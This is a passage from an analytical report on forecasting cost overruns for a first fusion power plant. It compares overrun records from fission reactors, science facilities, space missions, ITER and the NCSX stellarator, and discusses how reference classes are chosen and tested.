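Misreading a ratio as a percentage overrun can matter more than any of these choices. Some researchers divide the final cost by the estimate and call the result an overrun. Flyvbjerg and Bester list an average "cost overrun" of 1.40 for rail, meaning that railways cost 40% more than estimated on average, and *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) uses the same convention. Anyone who reads 1.40 as an overrun of 140% adds 100 percentage points to the forecast overrun.

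The preprint by Brown and colleagues contains this error twice. It describes Crossrail's increase as 128% and HS2's overrun as 260%, but both figures are the later cost as a percentage of the estimate.

| Project | Initial estimate | Later estimate | Ratio | Preprint's figure | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossrail | £14.8bn | £18.9bn | 1.28 | 128% | 28% |
| HS2 | £48bn | £125bn | 2.60 | 260% | 160% |

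The preprint gives no price year for either railway, so even the corrected percentages may include inflation.

The error casts doubt on the 118% average from STEP's public set of comparable projects. If this is also a ratio of final cost to estimate, the average overrun is only 18%, and an estimate of £5 billion becomes £5.9 billion instead of £10.9 billion. Brown and colleagues call the figure an uplift from the initial estimate and suggest adding more than 100%, which points to a true overrun. But they also call Crossrail's 128% an increase when it is a ratio, so the 118% could be either.

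A rough check favours the higher reading. Suppose the set contained ten projects, including Crossrail and HS2. For the ten ratios to average 118%, the other eight would have to average 99%, slightly under their estimates, which would be surprising for large and novel projects. But the check assumes that 118% is a simple average and that both railways belong to the set, and either assumption could be wrong. Until the individual figures are clear, 118% is not a safe basis for a budget.

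Averages can also differ because some analysts exclude extreme overruns. The British analysts leave out the highest and lowest 5%. Doing the same with the Dutch data would remove the largest overrun, 164%, on the Tweede Heinenoordtunnel. This was the first bored tunnel in the Netherlands, and its novelty makes it one of the more relevant cases for a first-of-a-kind plant.

### A record sheet for each project

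A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by filling in the same sheet for every project in the mixed class. If a project is missing an entry, it helps to calculate the P50 and P80 with and without that project.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Amount, date and source of the estimate, and its stage (first public figure, business case or decision to build) |
| Design maturity | AACE class, or the share of the design that was complete |
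| Prices | Currency, price year of the estimate and of the final cost, and the index used |
| Scope | What the estimate covered, what the builders delivered, and the cost of approved changes |
| Contingency | Base cost and allowances as separate amounts |
| Contributions in kind | Whether each figure includes them, at credited value or actual cost |
| Status | Finished, unfinished (with the share of the budget spent) or cancelled (with the reason and the last forecast) |
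| Duration | Starting point, planned finish and actual finish |
| Result | Both the ratio and the overrun, for example "1.28, or 28% over" |

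## The overrun records of fission plants, science facilities and space missions

Few published overruns include all the details on such a sheet. Among the sectors from which fusion forecasters borrow reference classes, fission has recorded overruns for nearly 200 plants, and spaceflight has carefully dated baselines. The main audits of science facilities count how many projects kept to their budgets but give few individual overruns.

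### Fission plants

Oxford Global Projects analysed its records of 202 new fission reactors for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the British government. The commission needed the figures to compare two ways of financing new plants, according to its *Nuclear Power Stations*.

| Reactor type | Plants with cost data | Average cost overrun | Median cost overrun | Share over budget | Average delay | Median delay |
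|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | 128 | 95% | 47% | 97% | 61% | 40% |
| Boiling water | 46 | 179% | 119% | 96% | 63% | 40% |
| Pressurised heavy water | 19 | 160% | 115% | 100% | 125% | 142% |

Almost every reactor went over budget, but for all three types the median overrun was well below the average.

Weighted by the number of plants, the average cost overrun is 121% and the average delay is 65%. Budzier's *Getting Big Things Done* gives 120% and 65% for nuclear power, measured from the decision to build and excluding inflation. Budzier runs Oxford Global Projects, so both sets of figures almost certainly describe the same plants, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

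The differences in cost overrun between reactor types are less certain than they look. Heavy water reactors had significantly larger overruns than pressurised water reactors. Boiling water reactors had the highest average overrun and outnumbered the heavy water reactors, but their overruns were not significantly larger than those of pressurised water reactors, possibly because they varied more widely.

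Region made a clearer difference. Oxford Global Projects found that cost overruns in Europe, the United States, Japan and the rest of the world all differed significantly from one another. Japanese plants had the smallest overruns and the shortest delays.

Delays also grew over time. Plants that opened in the 1980s had longer delays than those from the 1970s or earlier, and plants from the 1990s onwards had longer delays still. Cost overruns did not differ significantly between the three periods. They were weakly linked to the exact opening year (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05), but a dozen such tests could easily produce a result like that by chance. A forecaster who borrows from fission therefore has good reason to prefer recent plants when forecasting delay, but dropping the older plants when forecasting cost mostly discards data.

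### What the fission data can say about novelty

The fission data provide little evidence about how novelty, one of STEP's criteria for choosing projects, affects cost overruns. The comparison of seven first-of-a-kind plants with later copies found no significant difference in overruns, but with so few plants it could have detected only a very large one. If overruns have a standard deviation of 100 percentage points, which is plausible for plants whose overruns average 121%, the average of seven plants has a standard error of about 38 points. First-of-a-kind plants would then have had to overrun by about 75 points more than later ones for a standard test to detect the difference.

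The shorter delays of the first-of-a-kind plants may simply reflect their age, since the first plant of a design is older than its copies and older plants had shorter delays. Oxford Global Projects considers both samples too small for reliable estimates.

Weapons programmes provide better evidence about novelty. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a review of overrun studies, describes a 1962 study by Marshall and Meckling of 22 American military aircraft and missile programmes. They found that costs grew more in programmes that required a larger advance in knowledge, and the review reports that many later studies confirmed this. Novelty is therefore worth keeping as a criterion for choosing the projects in a reference class. But the fission data can't show how much to add for novelty, and they don't justify treating a first plant as no riskier than a copy.

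### Fission among other energy projects

*Beyond economies of scale* (2025), by Sovacool and Ryu, is the newest comparison of energy technologies. It covers 662 projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024, as Hurley reports for Boston University. Nuclear plants had the worst record of the ten technologies, with an average cost overrun of 102.5%, or $1.56 billion per plant. Solar farms and transmission lines often cost less than planned.

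Power Magazine reports an average overrun of 40.6% across all 662 projects. Together, the projects cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of about two-thirds. The average counts every project equally, while the combined figure gives more weight to projects with larger budgets, so those projects must have tended to have higher percentage overruns.

Ryu reports a significantly higher risk for projects above 1,561 megawatts. STEP, at a little over 100 megawatts, would count as small by that standard but will probably cost billions, so capacity is a poor measure of a prototype's scale. The sample also includes plants much smaller than STEP, since the minimum size for power plants was one megawatt, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

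A similar dataset from 2014 had average overruns of 117% for 180 reactors and 71% for 61 hydroelectric dams. In the 2025 data, hydropower averages only 36.7%. The final costs of dams finished by 2014 have not changed, so the difference must come from which projects the researchers chose or how they measured them. The nuclear averages vary less, at 102.5%, 117% and 120%, but the three datasets probably share many reactors, since the world has built only a few hundred.

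### Science facilities

The best portfolio figures for science facilities come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Office of Science Has Kept Majority of Projects within Budget* (2008) covers 42 projects of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which builds particle accelerators and similar facilities. Of the 27 finished projects, 24 kept to their original budgets and 21 to their original schedules. GAO counted a project as keeping to its budget or schedule if it overran by less than 10%.

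This is a far better record than fission's, but many of the projects, such as improvements to heating and air conditioning, have little in common with a fusion plant. The 42 projects had an average value of about $90 million, against $2.4 billion for the projects in STEP's confidential class. Two finished projects were late and over budget, and both involved scientific equipment (a neutrino detector and an accelerator upgrade).

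The Office of Science also stayed within budget by building less. The Spallation Neutron Source, a facility in Tennessee that cost more than $1 billion, opened with five scientific instruments instead of the ten in its baseline. The department's inspector general and the Office of Science disagreed about whether this had compromised the project's goals, which were too vague to show who was right.

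The National Science Foundation, which funds telescopes, research ships and polar stations, has had a "No Cost Overrun" rule since 2008. Each project gets a maximum cost that includes contingency, and managers must normally consider reducing the scope to stay within it before they ask for more money. GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026) covers seven major projects under construction, with a combined authorised cost of $2.165 billion. None had exceeded its authorised cost since June 2024, although four had slipped by 4 to 27 months.

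One of the seven was supposed to provide six new buildings in Antarctica. The foundation dropped four of them in 2022 as costs rose, and a fifth in 2024, which left only the lodging block. By July 2025 the foundation had moved almost $100 million of the project's money elsewhere but had not yet lowered the authorised cost of $410 million, and the project officially had no overrun.

Measuring overruns from June 2024 also makes the portfolio look better because it leaves out earlier increases. GAO had already reported that, by December 2023, the foundation had raised the budgets and extended the schedules of all five major projects then under construction. Cancelled projects are also left out. In 2025 the foundation ended a smaller project, an airborne radar, after a subcontractor raised its price by about $18 million.

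These overruns are too low to use directly in a fusion forecast. A neutron source can open with half its instruments, but a fusion power plant needs a complete blanket and a turbine before it can open. The forecast should use the overrun these facilities would have had if the agencies had built everything in the original plan, which is higher than the published one.

The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities have a worse record than its science projects. According to GAO, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for these facilities, has 28 major projects estimated to cost more than $30 billion in total. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that nine of those under construction have overrun by at least 20% or are expected to. Two buildings at a uranium plant in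 Tennessee account for 80% of the total overrun. With an average estimate of over $1 billion, the NNSA projects are closer in cost to a fusion plant than the science projects are.

### Space missions

NASA sets a cost baseline for each major project once the preliminary design is complete, and GAO compares later estimates with it every year. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 projects in development. Eleven had no cost overrun, one was slightly under its baseline, and six were over by 6% to 64%.

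The 18 projects have a median overrun of 0% and an average of 12%. Together they exceed their combined baseline of $28.7 billion by $4.7 billion, or 16.5%. The Orion crew capsule alone accounts for $3.5 billion of this, and without it the combined overrun falls to 5.7%.

Orion will leave the portfolio next year because it carried its first crew around the Moon in April 2026. Three other projects have finished, and NASA has discontinued an upgraded version of its Moon rocket. The remaining projects have a combined overrun of only 2.6%, so the portfolio will appear to have improved greatly even if none of them does any better.

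Similar swings have happened before. In its 2019 assessment, GAO put the portfolio's cost growth at 27.6%, largely because of the James Webb Space Telescope. Between 2023 and 2024 the total overrun fell from $7.6 billion to $4.4 billion, which GAO attributes mainly to two projects, a rocket and its ground systems, leaving the portfolio.

The median of 0% is also misleading because most of the 18 projects are unfinished, and GAO notes that new projects rarely report overruns in their first year. The mobile launch tower for the Moon rocket had no reported overrun when NASA halted it, although GAO calculated that its contractor's costs could exceed the baseline by more than $100 million. The four finished projects had overruns of −4%, 47%, 51% and 64%. Four projects are too few for a forecast, but their median of 49% shows that a median of 0% for mostly unfinished projects is a poor guide to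 final overruns.

Orion's overrun depends on which costs are counted and which baseline is used. Its development cost grew by 51%. Its total cost, which includes earlier design work, grew by 31%, because the same increase is a smaller share of a larger sum. Its total cost grew by only 7% from the new baseline NASA approved in 2021. All of these figures include inflation.

A longer record avoids most of the problem with unfinished projects. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 projects that had finished development since 2009 or were in the last phase of development. Thirty had overrun by less than 15%, so the median overrun is below 15%. Three projects in the Artemis Moon programme accounted for almost half of the total overrun.

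Prince and Smart's *Being Certain About Uncertainty* measures overruns from an earlier point, the review at which NASA settles what a system must do. The 132 projects in the paper, mostly NASA's, overran by 56% on average, with a median of 35%. Individual results ranged from 27% under the estimate to 498% over it. Seventeen projects met or beat their estimates, and 18 at least doubled them.

For 13 newer missions, they also report an average overrun of 23.9% measured from the requirements review and −2.7% measured from the later commitment. By then the design was more mature, and NASA policy recommends a budget with a 70% chance of meeting both cost and schedule. A fusion team with an early estimate and little contingency should therefore use the overruns measured from the requirements review.

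Prince and Smart found no correlation between the size of a project's estimate and its percentage overrun. This is evidence against using scale to choose a reference class, at least among space projects, but the energy data and the study of large dams support using it.

### The records side by side

| Record | Projects | Baseline | Average overrun | Median overrun | Largest overruns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
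| Fission reactors | 193 | Decision to build | 121% | 47% to 119%, by type | 43% of plants above 85% | Oxford Global Projects, Budzier |
| Nuclear plants in the energy dataset | Part of 662 | Expected construction cost | 102.5% | – | – | Hurley |
| Office of Science | 27 finished | Original budget | – | Under 10% | 3 projects at 10% or more | GAO, 2008 |
| National Science Foundation | 7 under construction | Authorised cost in June 2024 | 0% | 0% | None, after scope cuts | GAO, 2026 |
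| NASA, current | 18 in development | After preliminary design | 12% | 0% | Orion: 73% of the total | GAO, 2026 |
| NASA, since 2009 | 53 finished or nearly so | After preliminary design | – | Under 15% | 3 projects: almost half the total | GAO, 2025 |
| Mostly NASA, historical | 132 | Requirements review | 56% | 35% | 18 projects at 100% or more | Prince and Smart |

Despite the different baselines, it is fairly safe to conclude that fission plants have overrun by more than space missions. Prince and Smart measure overruns from an earlier stage than Oxford Global Projects does, which should make space missions look worse than reactors, but the missions' average overrun is still less than half that of reactors. Nobody can safely rank science facilities against either group, because the agencies reduced the scope of some projects to stay within budget.

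### Why a sector average is a poor summary

Overruns in most sectors have a heavy upper tail, so extreme overruns are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Costs can't fall far below an estimate, but they can rise to several times it. Prince and Smart could not fit their 132 projects with a lognormal (a standard skewed curve) alone, and had to attach a Pareto distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as very large fortunes, to its upper end.

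Nuclear power shows what this does to an average. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, quotes figures from *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and Gardner that uses the Oxford database. Of the nuclear projects, 55% overran by at least 50%, and these had an average overrun of 204%. For the overall average to be 120%, the other 45% must have averaged about 17%:

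0.55 × 204% + 0.45 × 17% ≈ 120%.

The average thus combines a group of plants that came fairly close to their estimates with a slightly larger group that, on average, cost three times as much as planned. The median overrun must be near the middle of the 50% to 85% range, because 55% of the projects overran by at least 50% and, by Budzier's figures, 43% overran by more than 85%. Using the average of 120% as an uplift would therefore not produce a P50 budget, and very likely not a P80 budget either.

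Budzier's figures for other types of project show that the average and the tail can even rank sectors differently.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share of projects above 85% | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 2% | 40% |
| Rail | 35% | 10% | 32% |
| Buildings | 57% | 18% | 29% |
| IT | 73% | 13% | 43% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 43% | 65% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 57% | 0% |

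Nuclear waste storage has the highest average overrun in the database, 238%. IT projects have a higher average overrun than buildings but are less likely to overrun by more than 85%. According to the book, 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and those overrun by 447% on average. They alone would produce an average of 80% across all IT projects, which is more than the actual average, so the other 82% must have cost about 9% less than planned on average. A budget that allowed for the average overrun would therefore be far too large for most IT projects and far too small for a few.

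A heavy tail also makes the average of a small sample unreliable. Prince and Smart drew 13 projects at random from their 132, averaged their overruns, and repeated this a million times. The averages ranged from −0.8% to 168%. Two analysts who each found 13 space missions could therefore report very different averages for the sector. STEP's small public set of comparable projects has the same weakness, even if its average of 118% is a true overrun.

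Averaging over more projects gives a steadier figure, but it can still hide large changes within a sector. A 1970 study included in the review of overrun research found an average overrun of 177% for 103 pre-1955 water projects by the US Bureau of Reclamation, a dam-building agency. For 54 projects from 1946 to 1960, the average was 9.4%. Inflation probably explains part of the difference, since neither figure excludes it, but a single average for the agency would not have described either group.

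A forecaster building a mixed reference class therefore needs the overrun of every project, not one average per sector. Suppose a class contains ten fission plants, five that overran by 20% and five by 220%. Replacing each overrun with the sector's average of 120% would leave the class average unchanged but lower the P80 from 220% to 120%, because the data would no longer show that five plants cost more than three times their budgets.

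## Why an overrun pattern may not carry over

Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, report that 118 NASA missions overran by a median of 46% and an average of 90%, almost the same as pressurised water reactors (47% and 95%). The NASA data go back to 1963 and show larger overruns than the other space records. Similar overruns can have different causes. Many of the problems with reactors happen on building sites, which space probes don't have. Either record helps to forecast a fusion plant only if the plant will run into similar problems. If it runs into both kinds, it could overrun by more than either sector.

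Similar overruns in two sectors do not, on their own, show that the causes are similar. In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018) found that the cost overruns of nuclear waste stores resembled those of nuclear power plants but not those of underground mines. They took this to suggest that waste stores and power plants also overrun for similar reasons. Yet nuclear projects and mines had similar delays, so the same reasoning would imply that they share causes of delay but not of cost overrun. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about the causes themselves.

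### Fission plants

The most detailed evidence on fission comes from the United States. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that the cost of American plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

To find out why, the researchers compared the cost of the same Westinghouse reactor design in 1976 and 1987, across 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. According to a government cost database they cite, the causes were the spread of new safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and too little time between engineering and construction.

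Labor productivity also fell five to six times faster at nuclear sites than in American construction overall. Interviews with workers suggest that 75% of their scheduled hours were unproductive, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

Rising costs lead to overruns only if estimators fail to anticipate them. They did fail at two recent nuclear projects, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in the industry's estimating guidelines. But most of the study explains why later plants cost more than earlier ones, rather than why plants cost more than their own estimates.

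Safety regulation accounts for only part of the increase in nuclear plant costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, and attributed about 30% of its cost growth from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Another 30% came from research and design changes, and the remaining 40% from worsening performance on site for other reasons. The share due to safety could be higher, because some of the design changes also served safety. The building's direct costs are only 3% to 4% of a plant's total, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant.

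### ITER

ITER's troubles come more from its components than from its building site. Its 2016 schedule promised a first plasma, a brief low-energy test, in 2025. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the missed date to the pandemic, first-of-a-kind components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems, and overly optimistic planning of manufacturing and assembly.

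ITER's 2024 schedule drops the early test and starts research in 2034 with a more complete machine. The first milestone has therefore slipped by nine years, but operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant, has slipped by only four, from 2035 to 2039. *ITER's new project baseline*, a summary by the Polish research institute IFPiLM, puts the additional cost at €5 billion.

Two of the defects were in parts already on site. Several sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, had edges that were the wrong shape for welding, so workers had to add metal and machine them again. Corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, and the project replaced the pipes completely.

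In-kind contributions make such problems harder to contain, because many organisations have to deliver parts that fit together. Europe made ten of ITER's large D-shaped magnets and Japan made nine, using superconducting wire from six of the project's seven members (Barabaschi, 2025, *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*). According to the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*, the new schedule "critically depends" on members delivering their components on time and to the required quality.

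The supply chain was also thin. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes of niobium-tin superconducting wire a year. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, which would have taken 47 years at that rate. Nine suppliers eventually made the wire in about eight years.

Some design work still overlaps with manufacturing. In 2024 the project changed the material of the first wall, which faces the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. Manufacturers had already finished more than half of the blocks that will support the wall, so designers must fit the new panels to those blocks while other parts of the wall are in production.

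Assembly has gone well under the new schedule. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth of nine vessel modules went in almost six months early. The seventh followed in November 2026, and the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's Korean-language report *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Hochwarth's *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (2026) explains that twelve robots then have to weld the sectors into one ring without distorting it. The early modules show that planners who have already made and repaired a component can schedule its installation fairly well. The builders of a first fusion plant won't have that experience when they set a budget.

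### The NCSX stellarator

NCSX is the clearest case of novel components causing an overrun, because it needed hardly any new buildings. It was a stellarator, a device that confines hot fuel with twisted magnetic coils, and its 18 main coils had to be within 1.5 millimetres of their intended positions.

Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *National Compact Stellarator Experiment Project Closeout Report* (2008) records how the estimate grew.

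| Date | Estimated cost | Planned completion | Increase from this estimate to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, conceptual design | $73.5m | June 2007 | 119% |
| February 2004, first baseline | $86.3m | May 2008 | 86% |
| July 2005, revised baseline | $92.4m | July 2009 | 74% |
| March 2008, last proposal | $160.6m | August 2013 | |

The Department of Energy cancelled the project two months after the last proposal.

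*Lessons Learned in Risk Management on NCSX*, by Neilson, Gruber and colleagues, gives the managers' account of what went wrong on the project. They knew the tolerances were risky and included a contingency of 28%. But producing the coils cost 90% more than estimated, and designing the coils and the vessel cost 210% more. Prototypes revealed some of the difficulty, but only after the budget was set. The team skipped a prototype for machining the coils' supports, a major operation that caused most of the delay in production. The original risk plan didn't cover assembly at all, because nobody had yet worked it out in enough detail to see the risks.

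The laboratory's report also lists ordinary management failures, including too few engineers early on, weak oversight and the loss of experienced staff to another project. A change to the annual funding in 2005 delayed completion further. Novelty was therefore not the only cause, even in this project. The parts were a technical success, and the team learned quickly, cutting the labour needed for each coil from 7,000 hours to about 1,000.

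### One-off missions and repeated rockets

Space missions can suffer from immature instruments, late testing and fixed launch dates, and NASA's InSight lander had all three problems. In 2015, a few months before the planned launch, tests found a leak in the vacuum container of its new seismometer. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months, so the launch slipped from March 2016 to May 2018, which cost about $150 million. The same leak would probably have cost much less if engineers had found it two years earlier, or if the lander could have launched in any month.

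Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute NASA's overruns to designing each mission as a one-off. They compare NASA with SpaceX, which builds the same rockets and capsules repeatedly and improves them in small steps. Nine in ten NASA missions went over budget. For 16 SpaceX missions, the share was five in ten and the median overrun was 1.5%.

Repetition may explain only part of the large difference between NASA's and SpaceX's cost overruns. NASA's baseline is the estimate made when it decided to invest, while SpaceX's is its winning bid, which comes later and is usually more certain. SpaceX's final cost is also measured as the price the customer paid. If a rocket costs more than planned under a fixed-price contract, SpaceX absorbs the loss and no overrun appears in the data.

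Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the baselines favour SpaceX. They argue that the gap is too large to be an accounting effect, partly because the company could not have stayed solvent if it had charged a tenth of its costs. That is a good defence of its low prices, but it does not rule out cost overruns of 20% or 30%, which a company can survive if its prices leave enough margin.

The American reactors are a further reason for caution, because costs there rose as designs were repeated. A rocket factory can repeat its work under nearly the same conditions, whereas each reactor has a different site, workforce and set of rules. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research in which standardisation reduced nuclear costs in France and the United States, so repetition may help if enough of the project stays the same. A first fusion plant can't copy an earlier one, but it can use repeated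 parts, as NCSX did with its coils.

### Which causes a fusion plant shares

Britain regulates fusion separately from fission and was the first country to do so, according to Methven's *STEP* (2024). Britain's STEP plant may therefore avoid some of the inspections that slowed American fission reactors. But rule changes during construction also set those reactors back, and Britain's fusion rules could change too, because they were written before any fusion plant was built. Other countries may be stricter. The French nuclear safety regulator oversees ITER, and Barabaschi lists regaining the regulator's trust among the project's main reforms.

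Separate rules for fusion won't prevent low productivity on site, because crews can run short of tools and materials whether they are building a fusion plant or a fission plant. Methven compares the scale of STEP's construction to that of a large fission plant. In *Can Fusion Energy be cost-competitive and commercially viable?*, Lindley, Roulstone and colleagues (2023) expect a large first fusion plant to take eight to ten years to build, about as long as a large fission plant.

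Overlap between design and construction is the cause of overruns most likely to carry over. Methven notes that reviewers of failed projects often blame it, but considers it unavoidable at STEP because some parts take so long to make or install that work on them must start before the rest of the design is ready. American reactors, ITER and NCSX all had some form of this problem.

A fusion power plant also needs more untried components than the experiments do, including a full blanket. Methven calls the plant's supply chain "embryonic". ITER has created an industry for niobium-tin wire, but many newer designs use high-temperature superconductors instead. Lindley and colleagues put the price of these at $80 to $100 per kiloampere-metre, compared with $6 for niobium-tin.

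How funding affects cost and delay depends on who builds the plant. Methven argues that only governments can realistically pay for a first full plant, since a prototype will not earn back its cost. Government funding exposes STEP to budget changes like the one that delayed NCSX. A private developer would avoid those changes, but it could run out of money, and it might quote a low cost to attract investors.

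| Cause of overruns | American fission plants | ITER and NCSX | Space missions | First fusion plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Yes | ITER, to some extent | Rarely | Possibly, even with separate rules |
| Low productivity on site | Yes, a major cause | Not at NCSX | No | Probably |
| Overlapping design and construction | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Components never made before | Seldom | Yes, a major cause | Often | Yes |
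| Thin supply chain | Recent plants, to some extent | ITER | Sometimes | Yes |
| Contributions in kind | No | ITER | Some joint missions | Not at STEP |
| Fixed launch dates | No | No | Planetary missions | No |
| Changes in public funding | Seldom | NCSX | Yes | STEP, but not private plants |

No source sector matches the last column. A first fusion plant will probably need a building site like a fission plant's and components as difficult as NCSX's. Most fission plants had fairly familiar components, and NCSX used existing buildings. Pooling their overruns gives a forecast between the two, but the fusion plant may face both problems at once. The forecast could therefore be too low even if every record in the class is accurate. Launch delays in the space records raise the forecast, but they affect only some missions.

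### The case for bias as the common cause

Differences between sectors would not matter much if overruns had the same root cause everywhere. Locatelli summarises Flyvbjerg's position as being that the particular features of a megaproject are "rather irrelevant", because the attitudes of the people behind it explain the overrun.

The argument for borrowing overrun data from other sectors starts with problems that every large project faces, such as late parts, rework and new rules. Planners know about these problems from earlier projects and could budget for them. A cracked pipe raises the cost of a project, but it causes an overrun only if the budget had no room for problems of that kind. An overrun therefore measures how far planners underestimated such problems, not how much trouble the project had. If optimism and the need to win approval distort estimates equally in every sector, railway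 overruns can be used to predict how far a fusion team will underestimate its costs, even though the technologies differ.

strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of the projects in Flyvbjerg's database, which covers more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, finished over budget, late or both. Unrelated technical problems would be unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

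Fusion projects provide examples too. In 2023, *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline*, from World Nuclear News, quoted Barabaschi as saying that there had been "no way even three years ago" of meeting ITER's 2025 date. He also said that the project had stopped hiding its problems. NCSX's managers knew that their coils would be difficult, but their method capped the contingency for any part of the project at 40%.

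Bias can explain why most projects overrun, but it doesn't alone determine by how much. Suppose that planners in two sectors are equally biased and budget for only half the cost of the problems ahead. Projects in both sectors have a base cost of £100 million. In the first sector, problems add 20% to the base cost, so the budget is £110 million, the final cost is £120 million and the overrun is 9%. In the second, problems add 200%, so the budget is £200 million, the final cost is £300 million and the overrun is 50%.

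Peter Love, a construction researcher whose work Locatelli reviews, argues that optimism and deception alone can't explain overruns. He criticises studies that examine causes one at a time, because causes often work together. Locatelli applies this to nuclear power, suggesting that plants may overrun because they lack standard designs and supply chains rather than because they are nuclear. If so, a forecaster would need to know whether the fusion plant also lacks standard designs and supply chains.

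### Differences between sectors and countries

Nuclear projects overrun by far more than solar ones, whereas equal bias alone should produce overruns of about the same size everywhere. Budzier and colleagues found a median cost overrun of 68% for nuclear power plants but 0% for mines deeper than 300 metres, which are also complex projects. Flyvbjerg's own comparison of NASA and SpaceX also suggests that a universal human tendency is not the only cause, unless the different baselines explain most of the gap.

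Defenders of the bias argument can reply that bias varies with planners' experience and incentives. This is plausible, and it would make the planners of a first fusion plant especially likely to underestimate cost and delay. But the defenders can then no longer claim that overruns transfer widely, and the forecaster has to check whether the fusion team has the same incentives and experience as the planners in the source sector.

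Differences between countries make the problem harder. Locatelli's review of transport studies includes these average overruns, with the number of projects in brackets.

| | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 19% (37) | 11% (138) |
| Rail | 11% (26) | 48% (16) |

Overruns seem to depend on the combination of sector and country. Korea does not have larger overruns than the Netherlands for both roads and rail, as it would if Korean planners were simply more optimistic. Rail does not have larger overruns than roads in both countries either, as it would if rail were simply harder to estimate. However, the rail samples are small and the studies may have measured costs differently.

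Fission overruns also differ by country, and Japanese plants had the smallest. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite an average overrun of 241%, excluding financing costs, for American plants begun after 1970. They also note that China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, although few independently verified cost figures exist for those countries. A British fusion team using fission as a reference class should therefore favour plants from countries whose regulation, site productivity and contracts resemble what it expects in Britain.

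## Testing whether two sectors can share a class

Judging similarity from the causes of overruns depends heavily on opinion. Some forecasters instead compare the overruns themselves and pool two sectors unless a statistical test finds a significant difference. The best-documented example is the 2018 forecast for nuclear waste storage in Switzerland by Budzier, Flyvbjerg, Garavaglia and Leed.

### The Swiss forecast

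Switzerland plans to put its nuclear waste in a deep geological repository, and the owners of its nuclear plants pay into a fund for this in advance. They must submit a new cost study every five years, and their contributions depend on it, according to the Swiss nuclear regulator (ENSI, 2026).

The energy foundation that commissioned the 2018 forecast had a stake in the answer. Its review of the plant owners' 2016 cost study had argued that such studies repeatedly set costs too low and that taxpayers or future electricity customers might have to cover the gap (Schweizerische Energie-Stiftung, 2017). The owners have the opposite interest, because a higher estimate raises their contributions. These interests are a reason to look closely at any judgment call, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

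Few repositories exist, so Budzier and colleagues collected 22 waste storage projects, including pools, dry stores and disposal sites. For comparison, they added 194 new nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines. Mines are a natural comparison because a repository consists largely of shafts and tunnels.

To decide which sectors belonged together, they used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the overruns, not their size. Suppose three stores overran by 20%, 70% and 150%, and four mines by −5%, 0%, 10% and 40%. Matching every store with every mine gives 12 pairs, and the store has the larger overrun in 11 of them. If the two sectors were alike, every ordering of the seven projects would be equally likely. There are 35 ways to place three stores among seven ranks, and four of these are at least this lopsided in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a result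 at least this lopsided if the sectors were alike, is therefore 4/35, or 0.11.

By convention, only a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. A comparison of the three stores and four mines couldn't have met that standard, because even if every store had overrun by more than every mine, the p-value would have been 2/35, or 0.057.

The Swiss comparisons of cost overruns came out as follows.

| Comparison | p-value | Significant? |
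|---|---|---|
| New power plants, high-level waste stores, and low and intermediate-level waste stores, against each other | Above 0.05 | No |
| All nuclear projects against underground mines | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| New power plants against mines deeper than 100 m | 0.047 | Barely |
| The two kinds of store, each against mines deeper than 100 m | 0.340 and 0.131 | No |

The median cost overrun was 68% for power plants and 0% for mines deeper than 300 metres. Budzier and colleagues found no strong evidence for splitting the nuclear projects, so they pooled those projects and dropped the mines. Delays did not differ significantly between nuclear projects and mines (p = 0.570), but the researchers left the mines out of that reference class too, to keep it consistent with the one for cost.

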